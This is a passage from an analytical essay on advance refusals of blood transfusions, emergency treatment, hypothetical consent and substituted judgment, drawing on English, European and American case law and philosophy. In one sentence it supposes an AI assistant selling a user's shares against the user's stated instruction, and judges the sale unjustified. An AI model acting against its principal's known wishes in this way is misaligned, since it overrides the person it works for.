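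Sections 24 to 26 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 now contain most of the English rules. Anyone aged 18 or over who has capacity may refuse a specified treatment in advance, in everyday language. Under section 25, the refusal is not valid if the person has since:

- withdrawn it while capable, which need not be in writing;
- given an attorney the power to decide about the same treatment; or
- done anything else "clearly inconsistent" with its remaining a fixed decision.

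Nor is it applicable if:

- the person can still make the decision;
- the treatment is not the one specified, or the specified circumstances are absent; or
- there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has happened which the person did not anticipate and which would have affected the decision.

A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must also be in writing, be signed by the person and a witness, and state that it applies even if life is at risk. Malette's card had no witness, so it would not bind an English doctor today, however sure everyone was that she meant it. It would only be evidence of her wishes when others decided what was in her best interests. These formal rules make compliant refusals easier to trust, but they invalidate some genuine ones. 39 Essex Chambers warns that a procedural mistake can lead a court to override what look like clear and strongly held views.

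The rule about unforeseen circumstances allows some of the prediction that Donaldson excluded, since somebody must judge how a new fact would have affected the person's choice. But the rule applies only if there is a new fact, such as a treatment that didn't exist when the person signed. The danger of death doesn't count as new when the person has written that her refusal applies even if her life is at risk.

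Under section 26, a valid and applicable refusal has the same force as if the patient had made it now, with capacity. The section also addresses a problem that had troubled Staughton in Miss T's case. A surgeon was liable if he operated against a valid refusal, but also if he held back because of a refusal that turned out to be invalid, and good faith was not clearly a defense to either claim. Now a doctor who gives treatment is liable only if he was satisfied that a valid and applicable refusal existed, and a doctor who withholds it is not liable if he reasonably believed there was one. So a doctor who is unsure runs less risk by treating, and he may continue life-sustaining treatment while a court decides.

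The Court of Protection's *Re PW* (2021) shows how much can depend on the words "clearly inconsistent". Mrs W was 80 and had Alzheimer's disease and severe anemia from a stomach tumor. Everyone accepted that the refusal of blood she signed in 2001 met the formal rules and covered the transfusion she needed. When a geriatrician asked whether she would have blood to save her life, she said she would, "if it was clean blood". Half an hour later she refused it, saying "In that case, I'll die" and that she had made her peace with Jehovah.

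The hospital argued that she had acted inconsistently with her refusal. Her daughters said she had never mentioned it to them, and that earlier in the year she had insisted on removing a do-not-resuscitate notice from her records. After a telephone hearing that ended at 3:25 a.m., Mr Justice Poole held that the refusal was not valid and that a transfusion was in her best interests.

It is hard to see a clear inconsistency in these facts. Mrs W gave two opposite answers within an hour, and the geriatrician eventually concluded that she could not make the decision. A person can also want resuscitation and still refuse blood. In the hospital's favor, she had not renewed the refusal in twenty years, and there was no evidence that she remembered making it.

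### Pindo Mulla v. Spain

Rosa Pindo Mulla, a Jehovah's Witness living in the Spanish town of Soria, documented her refusal more carefully than Malette had. In 2017 doctors found a fibroid in her womb and advised surgery. That August, in front of three witnesses, she signed an advance directive refusing blood and placed it in the regional register, which her hospital could consult electronically. The same day she signed a power of attorney that repeated the refusal, and she carried it with her. On June 6, 2018, the hospital in Soria admitted her because of further bleeding, and she refused in writing a third time on a consent form that she and a doctor both signed.

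By the next morning her hemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, was well under half its level two days before. The hospital decided to send her to La Paz, a hospital in Madrid known for treating patients without transfusions. The doctor wrote in the discharge report, partly in capital letters, that she refused blood and had signed a form saying so. She left by ambulance around noon, conscious and with her medical records, and told a doctor at La Paz about her position on blood.

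At 12:36 p.m., three anesthetists at La Paz faxed the duty judge, who handles urgent applications. They wrote that a Jehovah's Witness was on her way with active bleeding, and that she had verbally rejected "all types of treatment". They did not give her name or age or mention any written refusal. The judge consulted a forensic doctor, who warned of a serious risk to life and noted that nobody knew whether the patient could give or refuse consent. A prosecutor saw no "reliable evidence" of a refusal. At 1:36 p.m. the judge authorized whatever medical or surgical measures were necessary to save the patient's life.

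Pindo Mulla reached La Paz about an hour later and scored as fully alert on the standard scale of consciousness. She expected doctors to block the arteries feeding the fibroid, which requires no major surgery. Nobody told her about the judge's order or the operation, or asked whether she would accept blood, and she did not repeat her refusal. At 3 p.m. staff took her into the operating theater, where surgeons removed her womb and gave her three transfusions. She learned about the order, the operation and the transfusions the next day.

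Her appeals in Spain failed. The provincial court assumed that she had been able to decide for herself that afternoon, so her advance directive did not apply. The court also required a written refusal. She had signed the original consent form, but the copy she obtained from the hospital in Soria lacked her signature. The court did not ask why, if she had been capable, nobody at La Paz had offered her a form to sign.

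She then complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have broken the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), the court's Grand Chamber of 17 judges held unanimously that Spain had violated her right to respect for private life, read in the light of her freedom of religion. The judges objected to how the decision was made, but did not question that she had been in danger or that the doctors had saved her life.

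Paragraphs 148 to 150 of the judgment give a test for refusals of life-saving treatment in an emergency. The patient must have had capacity, decided freely and been aware of the implications. The decision must be clear, specific and unambiguous, and it must represent the patient's current position. The medical staff must also know of it. If there are reasonable grounds to doubt any of this, urgent treatment does not violate the patient's autonomy, but those in charge must first make reasonable efforts to resolve the doubt. If they still cannot establish that the patient refuses, they must protect her life.

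Those efforts were missing at La Paz. The fax described Pindo Mulla's refusal of one treatment as a refusal of all treatment, although she was traveling 240 kilometers to get treated. It also omitted her written refusals. The forensic doctor, the prosecutor and the judge all relied on this fax, so consulting three people did not correct its errors. Spain argued that she might have changed her mind once the alternative treatment was no longer possible, as some patients at La Paz do, but that possibility was a good reason to ask her.

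The judges awarded her €12,000 by nine votes to eight. The eight dissenters thought the finding in her favor was compensation enough, because the violation was "essentially procedural" and the court did not say how the duty judge should have decided. They also feared that doctors would hesitate in emergencies if every transfusion that later proved unwelcome violated the Convention. Judge Ktistakis, joined by one colleague, instead thought the ruling "rather paternalistic" and regretted that the court had not clearly affirmed a patient's right to decide when her choice endangers nobody else.

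### Lindholm v. Denmark

Seven weeks later, a case with better evidence of the patient's wishes had the opposite outcome. In September 2014 Leif Lindholm, a 67-year-old Danish Witness who took blood thinners, fell about two meters through a roof. He was carrying a refusal of blood that he had signed in 2012. He had also refused a transfusion in person in 2010, against medical advice, while hospitalized with serious internal bleeding. After the fall he was disoriented and then lost consciousness. His family told the staff repeatedly that he did not want blood.

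For three days the doctors tried other treatments, including drugs to reduce bleeding and stimulate blood cell production. When his hemoglobin had fallen to about a third of its earlier level, they gave him one bag of blood. He died a month later of causes unrelated to the transfusion.

Under Danish law, a refusal of blood binds doctors only if the patient makes it during the current illness, after a health professional has explained the consequences. Doctors must take an earlier refusal into account, but it does not bind them. Two of three judges in a Danish appeal court thought that applying this rule to Lindholm violated his rights, because a patient who arrived unconscious could never make a binding refusal. They found no reasonable doubt about his wishes, and the chief physician had testified that he never doubted what the family told him. Denmark's Supreme Court (Højesteret) reversed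 the ruling, according to its summary, *Blood transfusion to member of Jehovah's Witnesses was legal* (2022).

In *Lindholm and the Estate after Leif Lindholm v. Denmark* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation. It held that each state may decide whether advance refusals bind doctors. Spain had chosen to make them binding and then failed to operate its own system, whereas Denmark had chosen not to, and its doctors had followed the law. Scotland had made a similar choice to Denmark's: 39 Essex Chambers noted in 2012 that Scottish legislation required others to take account of a person's past wishes but had no equivalent of the English sections.

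Danish ministers had defended the rule in 1998 by saying that an unconscious patient might have preferred to live, that new treatments might have changed his mind, and that his real wishes would be too hard to document. These are reasonable worries about advance refusals in general, but none rested on anything about Lindholm. The outcome supports the critics who called the earlier ruling procedural. A European patient can insist that doctors properly follow the national rules on advance refusals, but cannot insist that those rules make a refusal binding.

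### Reasonable doubt and disagreement

A doubt about an advance refusal is reasonable when it rests on a fact about the particular patient or refusal. AE's change of religion and the misleading answer Miss T received about substitutes were both such facts. Shulman had only questions he could have asked about anyone who carried a card.

Some doubts about a refusal are really disagreement with it. A doctor may think that the refusal is foolish, that the religious belief behind it is false, or that anyone close to death would choose to live, but none of these is evidence that the patient has stopped refusing. A doctor can check for this by imagining that the patient had left an equally old card asking for blood. Few doctors would wonder whether her family had pressed her to sign it. The comparison isn't perfect, because a mistaken refusal can kill her. That risk justifies looking harder for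 evidence, but not treating a bare possibility as evidence.

How hard doctors should look for evidence of the patient's wishes depends on the time available. If the patient is awake, they can ask her. Otherwise they can search a register or telephone the hospital that treated her before. Relatives can help as witnesses to what she said, though Donaldson pointed out that in English law they had no right to consent or refuse for her. When Malette's daughter objected, Robins treated her objection only as confirming the card. There may even be time to go to court, since judges heard the cases of Miss T and Mrs W in the middle of the night.

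When there is real doubt about a patient's refusal of blood, the English and European judges agree that doctors should treat. The usual argument is that wrongly withholding blood is the worse mistake, because a patient who dies can't complain afterwards, as a patient wrongly given blood can. A committed Jehovah's Witness would reject that comparison because she believes that accepting blood may deprive her of eternal life. But doctors cannot use that belief to resolve a doubt about whether the patient still holds it.

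## Emergency treatment and hypothetical consent

Doctors who treat an unconscious patient without knowing what she wants still need a legal ground for touching her. In Malette's case, Justice Robins of the Ontario Court of Appeal quoted the conditions for emergency treatment from Prosser and Keeton, a standard American textbook on torts (civil wrongs such as battery):

- The patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to decide, and nobody with legal authority to act for her is available.
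- It reasonably appears that waiting for a valid consent would risk death or serious injury, which prompt action would avoid.
- A reasonable person would consent, and this patient probably would too.

All three conditions must hold before a doctor can treat someone without consent. If a man knocked out in a fall also has a bad tooth, the dentist must wait until the man wakes up, however likely he is to want it pulled. If a woman is bleeding heavily but is awake and lucid, the doctor has to ask her. The condition about consent concerns both what people in general would want and what this particular patient would want. A doctor who knows nothing about the patient can only go by what most people would want.

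### Why courts prefer necessity to implied consent

An unconscious patient has done nothing from which anyone could infer permission, yet lawyers have often said that such a patient gives implied consent to emergency care. In *Marshall v. Curry* (1933), Chief Justice Chisholm of Nova Scotia called implied consent in these cases a fiction and preferred to "put consent altogether out of the case". Siebrasse (1989), commenting on the trial ruling in Malette's case, quotes Chisholm's alternative view that a surgeon has a duty to save the patient's life or health and should not be liable for honestly carrying it out. Robins also thought that necessity was the more accurate explanation.

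Whether emergency treatment is justified by hypothetical consent or by necessity affects how far a doctor may go. Limits based on consent would depend on what the patient agreed to, and she agreed to nothing, so necessity bases them on the danger she is in. Necessity is also a more honest justification, because nobody has to tell her afterwards that she gave permission for something she had never heard of.

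Robins still relied on prediction, however. He wrote that, on either explanation, the law assumes that the patient, as a reasonable person, would want help. On his account, the danger justifies treatment only if the patient would probably have agreed to it.

The House of Lords, then England's highest court, interpreted necessity differently in *F v West Berkshire Health Authority* (1989), usually called *Re F*. F was 36, had lived in a mental hospital since she was 14, and had the general mental capacity of a child of four or five. She had begun a sexual relationship with another patient. Everyone in the case agreed that pregnancy would be disastrous for her and that sterilization was in her best interests, but no person or court had the power to consent for her.

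Lord Goff started from simpler cases. A man who drags another out of the path of an oncoming vehicle commits no wrong, even though he uses force without permission. Roman law let people manage the affairs of someone who was away from home for a long time, and English law let a ship's master in a distant port act for an owner he could not reach. From the shipping cases and others like them, Goff drew two requirements. It must be necessary to act when communicating with the person is not practicable, and the action must be one a reasonable person would take in the best interests of the person being helped. He also ruled out acting when someone more suitable is available and willing, or against the person's known wishes, so far as they can form wishes rationally.

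Under Goff's test, what others may do for a patient depends on whether the patient will be able to decide later, not on what the patient would have agreed to. The test doesn't require an emergency, which Goff considered only a common reason why action becomes necessary. If an accident has knocked someone out, the surgeon should do no more than is reasonably required before the patient wakes up and can discuss the rest. If the patient will never be able to decide, Goff saw no point in waiting, so the same principle covers routine dental work, help with dressing and, in F's case, sterilization.

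This stretches "necessity" far, since F was healthy and in no immediate danger. In the court below, Lord Justice Neill had wanted a stricter test, which required most experts to think it unreasonable not to offer the operation. Goff rejected it because he feared it would deny useful treatment to people who cannot consent. But people who look after a patient may also find her sterilization convenient, as the judges knew from American cases. The Supreme Court of Canada had forbidden sterilizing such patients except for medical treatment. Most of the judges in *Re F* said only that doctors should, as good practice, ask a court first. Lord Griffiths would have made this compulsory, and he seems right, because when nobody expects the patient to speak for herself, the only check left is someone else's view of her interests.

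### Treatment that can wait

Anesthesia raises the question of timing most clearly, because the patient could decide an hour ago and will be able to again tomorrow. *No waiver necessary for a medical emergency*, a short legal explainer, describes *Marshall v. Curry*, in which a patient went in for a hernia repair. The surgeon found a badly damaged testicle and removed it because he could not otherwise treat the hernia. The patient sued and lost. Neither he nor the surgeon had expected the problem, and the court accepted that the surgeon had acted to protect the patient's health and possibly his life.

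In another Canadian case, a surgeon performing a Caesarean section sterilized the patient because she had fibroids that might endanger her in the future. She won $3,000. Case Judgments' *Murray v McMurchy* explains that the fibroids posed no immediate threat and that a general consent form signed by her husband did not authorize the sterilization. Siebrasse draws from this case the rule that a surgeon may exceed the patient's consent only if waiting would be unreasonable, not merely less convenient. Some American courts apply a similar rule. *Chambers v. Nottebaum*, a 1957 Florida decision, quotes it as covering unanticipated conditions that will endanger the patient if the surgeon does not treat them.

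The surgeon in *Murray* may well have thought that his patient would rather avoid a second operation. Even if he had known that nine out of ten women in her position would have agreed with him, that would not have given him permission, because he could have asked her the next day. Goff mentioned both Canadian cases but left the question open for England.

### When the doctor knows of a refusal

Malette's case showed that the emergency exception does not apply when a patient is known to have refused the treatment, because nobody can then assume that the patient would want it. Goff's test does not depend on that assumption, so he needed a separate rule against acting contrary to the patient's known wishes.

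Hop Sang injured his hand badly in a car accident in Alberta. He asked the surgeon, Mulloy, to repair the hand but not to amputate it, because he wanted his own doctor in another city to treat it too. He asked again in the operating room. According to Quimbee's *Mulloy v. Hop Sang*, Mulloy answered that he would be governed by what he found once Hop Sang was under anesthetic. Hop Sang spoke little English, probably did not understand, and did not reply. Mulloy found that he could not save the hand and amputated it, and two other physicians supported his decision. Mulloy then sued Hop Sang for his fee. PastPaperHero's *Mulloy v. Hop Sang* reports that the court refused him the fee and found him liable for battery, with modest damages, even though the amputation was necessary and he had performed it properly.

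The Pennsylvania Supreme Court took a different view of refusals in a case much like Malette's. It held that only a "fully conscious contemporaneous decision" by the patient could outweigh evidence of medical necessity, so a card could never be enough. Siebrasse thought this rule too rigid but preferred its result to Malette's. He argued that nobody can calmly judge whether a refusal is valid while a patient is bleeding to death, and that even judges struggle. In eleven of the sixteen American cases he found where patients had refused blood in person, the judges who had to make the life-or-death decision ordered a transfusion.

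These figures support leniency towards doctors who make an honest mistake under pressure, but they do not show that the transfusions were permissible. They could equally be evidence that people in a crisis tend to override refusals they ought to respect, which would be a reason for a firm rule. Siebrasse himself accepted that Jehovah's Witnesses keep their right to refuse blood in an emergency, but he worried that a card might not communicate a refusal clearly enough.

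### "They would agree, so I may"

Someone who acts without permission often says that the other person would have agreed. As an argument, this has two premises:

1. If somebody asked her under certain conditions, she would agree to this.
2. Others may do to a person whatever she would agree to under those conditions.
3. So I may do this to her.

The first premise is a prediction, and better evidence can make it more reliable. The second is a moral claim, which evidence about what she would say cannot establish. The choice of condition also matters, because "if she were awake" changes very little about her, while "if she were rational" may replace her with somebody who agrees with the speaker.

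The best-known attack on the second premise comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. *The Original Position* (Dworkin, 1973) criticizes John Rawls, who had defended his principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they did not know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose two poker players discover mid-hand that the deck is one card short. One wants to abandon the hand and says the other would have agreed before the game to a rule requiring this. That may be true, but the imagined agreement only draws attention to the rule's fairness and would not justify an unfair rule.

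In Dworkin's other example, you don't know on Monday what your painting is worth and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday you learn that it is valuable. Nobody can fairly make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because you would have accepted that price on Monday.

Dworkin nevertheless made an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If there is every reason to think the man would consent to a transfusion, that helps to justify giving it, even if he later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. Dworkin argued that the man's will inclined towards the transfusion at the time and in the circumstances in which the doctor acted, so he lost nothing by not being consulted.

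That is true only because the doctor couldn't consult him. The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil imagines a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Predicting that she would say yes doesn't give you her permission to skip the question.

### Enoch's defense

In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) tries to explain why hypothetical consent seems important in some cases and absurd in others. One of two objections he takes seriously is that consent is a power that has no effect unless someone uses it, just as water you would have had under other conditions does not quench your thirst.

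The other objection is that hypothetical consent seems to add nothing to the justification for treatment. An unconscious patient would accept a transfusion for certain reasons, such as wanting to live or to finish a project. If those reasons explain why she would consent, and her hypothetical consent explains why the doctor may act, then the reasons themselves explain why the doctor may act.

Enoch accepts everything except that last step, and he argues by analogy with chemistry. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, but its solubility can still be the best explanation of a biological fact, because any of those structures would have had the same effect. Similarly, the patient might accept a transfusion out of joy in life, fear of death or duty to her family. If the doctor may give it in all these cases, but not when she would refuse, then whether she would consent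 matters in its own right.

This shows only that hypothetical consent could matter. To show that it does, Enoch compares three unconscious patients who would gain equally from a transfusion. One would happily accept it, another is a Christian Scientist who would refuse because of her faith, and the third would refuse because he is terrified of needles. Enoch is confident that a doctor may transfuse the first and third patients, but he finds the Christian Scientist's case more troubling. Her objection is part of who she is and she wants to keep it, while the frightened patient may wish he could get rid of his fear.

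Enoch distinguishes two values that people call autonomy: nonalienation, which is living in accordance with your own deep commitments, and sovereignty, which is having the last say. He illustrates sovereignty with a daughter who worries about her father's health and refuses to pass him the salt. The father's deepest commitments do not concern salt, but once he insists, the decision is his. Enoch argues that hypothetical consent can sometimes serve nonalienation but cannot serve sovereignty, because what the father would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant to whether he has the last say. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), Enoch uses the same two values to examine actual consent, which he considers both extremely important and often suspicious.

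The distinction explains a good deal, but Enoch lets sovereignty lapse too easily. He says that if the patient who fears needles refuses a transfusion and then passes out, the main problem with giving it to him has just been solved. That is not the law. Robins said that if Malette had refused blood aloud before losing consciousness, her refusal would still have bound Shulman. Otherwise a doctor could get around any refusal he thought superficial by waiting for the patient to faint, and a surgeon could do it by giving the anesthetic. Enoch's view is more convincing when the patient has never refused and others are only guessing that he would have. Enoch also says he is not designing rules for institutions, and he recognizes the danger of letting the state decide which of a person's commitments are deep.

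### What the emergency exception adds

The emergency exception does not rest on the bare claim that the patient would agree. It supports a more limited conclusion with more premises:

1. She would probably agree to this treatment if doctors could ask her.
2. They cannot ask her, and nobody with authority to answer for her is available.
3. Waiting until they can ask would risk death or serious injury.
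4. They have no knowledge of a refusal, after whatever checks the time allows.
5. So they may do what the danger requires until she can decide.

The patient cannot currently make a decision, so the doctors are not taking one away from her. They can't wait until she is able to decide, because delay may settle the matter for good. She has also expressed no earlier decision for them to contradict. Doing nothing would still impose an outcome she did not choose, so the doctors have to rely on a guess about her whatever they do. A prediction can therefore legitimately guide them, although it could not help the surgeon in *Murray*.

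The argument fails if any of these premises is missing. For example, an AI assistant may be unable to reach a user on a long flight and may have good reason to sell the user's shares quickly, but the argument does not justify the sale if the user has said not to sell them.

### Mill's bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill wrote that a bystander may seize the man without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". In Enoch's version, the two people share no language and an interpreter is on the way. Enoch uses the case as an example of hypothetical consent, since the man would change his plans if he knew the bridge was unsafe, but notes that Mill does not put it that way. Mill relies on what the man actually wants now, which is to cross the river alive.

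The bridge case does not meet Prosser and Keeton's conditions, because the man is conscious and capable. It does fit Goff's principle, which requires only that communication is not practicable, and it closely resembles Goff's example of the man in the path of a vehicle. But Enoch says the man on the bridge is actively withholding consent, and on Enoch's account hypothetical consent cannot satisfy a person's claim to have the last say.

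He suggests a way out with the example of a composer whose score seems to contain a slip. Correcting it may respect her authority over her own music, because it carries out what she was trying to write. But if she insists that it is not a slip, nobody can correct it and still claim to respect her authority. The man on the bridge is also making a mistake about how to carry out his own plan, because he decided to cross without knowing that the bridge is about to collapse. Holding him back for a minute lets him decide whether to cross anyway. If the interpreter explains the danger and he still wants to go, the reason for holding him no longer applies.

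Mill thought that if the bridge is only risky, a bystander should warn the person crossing it but not use force, unless the person is a child, delirious or in some similar state, because only the person taking the risk can judge whether it is worthwhile. The example therefore does little to justify overriding an informed refusal. Ms B already knew the facts that anyone could tell her, and nobody could have made her go through two years of rehabilitation just to give her time to decide.

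### Emergency research without consent

A doctor can usually assume that an unconscious patient wants standard treatment, but a researcher testing a new treatment for cardiac arrest has much less reason to assume that the patient would agree to take part, because nobody yet knows whether the treatment works and some patients may receive a placebo. Still, doctors cannot improve emergency care without testing treatments on people too ill to consent. In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a "narrow exception" for such trials (*Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent*, 1996).

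The rule is section 50.24 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*. It requires approval from an institutional review board, the committee that reviews research on people, and agreement from a physician not otherwise involved in the study. The board must find that the patients' lives are in danger and that existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. The treatment being studied must be too urgent to wait for consent from a patient's legal representative. Researchers must also have no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance, since otherwise they could ask for consent while people were still well. The trial must offer each patient a prospect of direct benefit, supported by animal or other early studies, and be impracticable without the exception.

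Further duties apply at each stage:

- Before the trial, there must be consultation with representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which the patients will come. Those communities must also receive public information about the plans, risks and expected benefits.
- When a patient arrives, researchers must try to reach a legal representative while the treatment could still work and, if feasible, ask for consent. If they cannot reach one, they must try to find another family member and ask whether that person objects. They report these efforts to the board, and an independent committee monitors the trial's data.
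- Afterwards, someone must tell the patient about the trial as early as feasible, or tell a representative or relative if the patient is still incapacitated, and explain that the patient can leave at any time without penalty. When the trial ends, the researchers must publish the results and describe who took part.

The Department of Health and Human Services has a nearly identical waiver for research that the FDA does not regulate, but UCSF's *Research in Emergency Settings* notes that the waiver excludes prisoners, pregnant women and fetuses.

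There are good reasons to demand more of people who plan an emergency trial than of a doctor treating one patient. The doctor has to act quickly, but the planners have months to consult and to prepare for objections. A trial also applies the same assumption, that the patient would consent, to everyone it enrolls. If 80 percent of eligible patients would agree to take part, a trial that enrolls 1,000 of them without asking will include about 200 who would have refused, and nobody can tell which ones.

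Public consultation could show that many people object to a trial, and the board could then reject or change it. But consultation cannot identify which individuals would refuse, and a community's representatives cannot consent on behalf of a stranger. A relative may know the patient's views, if researchers find one in time. The right to withdraw from the trial does little for a patient who has already received the only dose.

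An advance opt-out would let people who object identify themselves. ACRP's *Best Practices for Handling Informed Consent in Emergency Medical Cases* (2024), guidance from an association of clinical researchers, says that research without permission is possible when the patient's wishes are unknown, which implies that a known refusal should exclude a patient. The federal rule doesn't require researchers to offer an opt-out, but they could do so during the public consultation, for example by giving people who object a bracelet that ambulance crews know to look for. The bracelet would protect only people who had heard about the trial and were wearing it when they collapsed.

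## Substituted judgment

After an emergency, a surrogate usually takes over making decisions from the surgeon. The surrogate has more time and often knows the patient well. In much of the United States, the legal standard for the surrogate's decisions is substituted judgment.

Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, divide the substituted judgment standard into two parts. The first is the counterfactual question of what this patient would decide in her present circumstances if she had the capacity. The second is the normative claim that the right choice for her is the one she would make if she had that capacity.

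If the woman with failing kidneys refused dialysis in a valid directive before a stroke left her unable to decide, her doctors follow an instruction. If she left nothing in writing, but her daughter remembers how she hated hospitals and turned down a pacemaker at 70, and concludes that she would refuse, the daughter is making a substituted judgment. She is inferring what her mother would decide, because her mother left no decision about dialysis to follow. A doctor who knows nothing about the woman might say that any sensible person in her condition would want dialysis. That is only the hypothetical consent of a reasonable person, and unlike the daughter's judgment, it takes no account of the woman's own peculiarities.

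### From family money to Karen Quinlan

Substituted judgment began in English property cases in the early nineteenth century, when courts could spend the money of people who had lost their reason only for those people's benefit. Phillips and Wendler (2014), in *Clarifying substituted judgement*, explain that this prevented judges from helping needy relatives even when the owner would clearly have wanted to. The judges got around the rule by asking what the owner would have done if sane. Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, calls this a legal fiction and says that courts alternated between two versions of it. Sometimes they asked what any reasonable "lunatic" would give, so a reasonable request needed little further evidence. At other times they asked what the particular person would give, which required evidence about that person and left less room for abuse.

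The same ambiguity reappeared in the case that brought the idea to public attention. Karen Quinlan was 22 and in a persistent vegetative state, in which a person has reflexes but shows no sign of awareness. Her father asked her doctors to disconnect her respirator, and they declined. In *In Re Quinlan* (1976), the New Jersey Supreme Court imagined her "miraculously lucid for an interval" and aware that she would soon return to the same condition. The judges had no doubt that she could then choose to stop the respirator, even if that meant she would die.

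The judges found it harder to say whether she would choose it. Friends had testified about earlier conversations with her, but the judges thought this evidence too weak to show what she would choose. They still let her guardian and family give their "best judgment" of what she would do, because otherwise she would lose her right just because she could not exercise it. They held that her father had no such right of his own.

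The court set aside the testimony about Karen and supported its ruling by remarking that most people would choose the same for themselves or those closest to them. That may have been a safe guess in her condition, but the same reasoning would lead to the same answer for a patient who would have chosen differently. Under the court's arrangement, only the family could recognize such a patient, from their knowledge of her, and the court did not say what they had to know.

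### Joseph Saikewicz

A year later, the highest court in Massachusetts applied the standard to Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukemia and a profound intellectual disability who had never been able to make such decisions. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990), the Massachusetts judges reasoned that people with and without capacity have equal human dignity and so must have the same right to refuse treatment. They concluded that a court should work out what Saikewicz would have decided, and they allowed doctors to withhold chemotherapy.

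Critics call this a fiction, and for a patient like Saikewicz they are right. Quinlan had once held opinions that her family could try to apply to her new situation. But a Saikewicz capable of deciding would have lived a different life, and nothing about the real Saikewicz reveals what that man would want. In 1981 New York's highest court refused to use substituted judgment for John Storar, a 52-year-old man with bladder cancer and a disability similar to Saikewicz's, because the judges thought it "unrealistic" to ask what he would want if he were competent. They ruled that his blood transfusions should continue because he would deteriorate without them and they did not cause him excessive pain.

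*Proxy consent to clinical research participation* quotes a principle that explains the difference. The principle, written about enrolling people in research, holds that as a surrogate's knowledge of someone's values approaches zero, so does the ethical validity of the decision. The facts that could properly guide a decision for Saikewicz were facts about his welfare, such as how he would experience a harsh treatment that nobody could explain to him. The Massachusetts judges were right that he deserved as much respect as anyone else, but a careful decision about his welfare would have shown him that respect without inventing a choice for him.

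### Nancy Cruzan and the standard of proof

On January 11, 1983, Nancy Cruzan lost control of her car on a Missouri road. Paramedics restarted her heart and breathing, but her brain had been without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes. She entered a persistent vegetative state, and medical experts thought she could live another thirty years with a feeding tube. Her parents asked the hospital to stop the feeding, but its staff refused without court approval.

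The main evidence of Cruzan's wishes came from Athena Comer, a friend who had shared a house with her. About a year before the accident, they had talked seriously for half an hour about Comer's sister, who had died suddenly and would have been in a vegetative state if she had survived the night. Comer testified that Cruzan said several times that she would not want to live like that, unable to do things for herself even "half way". Cruzan's mother and sister were certain she would want the feeding stopped.

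The trial judge authorized the parents to stop the tube feeding, but Missouri's Supreme Court reversed. It called Cruzan's remarks unreliable and said that nobody could make this choice for her without a formal living will or "clear and convincing" evidence of her wishes. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Constitution allowed Missouri to demand such evidence. The majority assumed that a capable person has a constitutional right to refuse tube feeding. But someone else had to exercise that right for Cruzan, and the state could insist on proof that the choice was hers. The majority did not doubt that her parents were loving, but saw "no automatic assurance" that a family's view would match the patient's.

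A standard of proof is how sure a judge must be before accepting a claim. "Clear and convincing" lies between the ordinary civil standard (more likely than not) and the criminal standard (beyond a reasonable doubt). One definition quoted in the ruling requires evidence that produces a "firm belief or conviction".

By demanding "clear and convincing" evidence, courts treat wrongly stopping the feeding as considerably worse than wrongly continuing it, though they do not put a number on the standard. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the patient would have refused the feeding. Stopping it is then a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and continuing it is a mistake with probability *p*. If stopping wrongly is *k* times as bad as continuing wrongly, stopping has the lower expected harm only when *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold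 is one half, as in an ordinary civil case. If stopping wrongly is three times as bad, the threshold is 75 percent.

The majority thought that wrongly stopping treatment was worse than wrongly continuing it because death is final, whereas new evidence, a medical advance or a change in the law might correct a decision to continue. It also worried that some families would not act in the patient's interest, and that there might be nobody at a hearing to argue the other side. The higher standard therefore protects a patient who would have wanted to live but whose relatives are mistaken or have motives of their own. It works against patients who would have refused treatment but said so only in conversation. If judges require a 75 percent likelihood of refusal and hear 100 cases in which the evidence makes it 70 percent likely, they will keep all 100 patients on feeding tubes, although about 70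 would have refused.

Justice William Brennan, dissenting, replied that wrongly continuing treatment is as irrevocable for the patient as wrongly stopping it, because nobody can undo years of a degraded existence or the way they distort her family's memory of her. He objected that Missouri required no proof that Cruzan would want to continue. He also thought the state court had made its finding less accurate by ignoring what she had said to her family. A court that fears one-sided evidence can appoint an independent guardian to look for more, and Cruzan's guardian had agreed with her parents. Brennan cited surveys in which 9 to 23 percent of Americans had put treatment instructions in writing, so a rule that favors formal documents would fail most people. He also warned that doctors and families might hesitate to start a treatment they could not later stop.

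Brennan has the better argument about which evidence to admit, since a court trying to find out what a patient wanted has no good reason to ignore the people who knew her. But the majority was right that a decision to continue treatment can sometimes be corrected. Brennan had dismissed the discovery of new evidence as "more hypothetical than plausible", yet within months more of Cruzan's friends came forward to say what she had told them. A Missouri judge found the evidence clear and convincing, doctors removed the feeding tube, and she died in December 1990.

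A state that accepts only specific statements about the treatment in question has in effect abandoned substituted judgment and requires an advance refusal. New York's highest court did this openly in 1988. It ordered a feeding tube for a 77-year-old woman over her family's objections because it thought no person or court should decide what quality of life another person would find acceptable. Massachusetts had been far more permissive in the case of Earle Spring. According to *An Ethical Façade?*, a study of how medical students understand the standard, Spring had never clearly said whether he would want treatment, but his family believed he would have chosen to stop it.

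### Why a hypothetical choice should bind anyone

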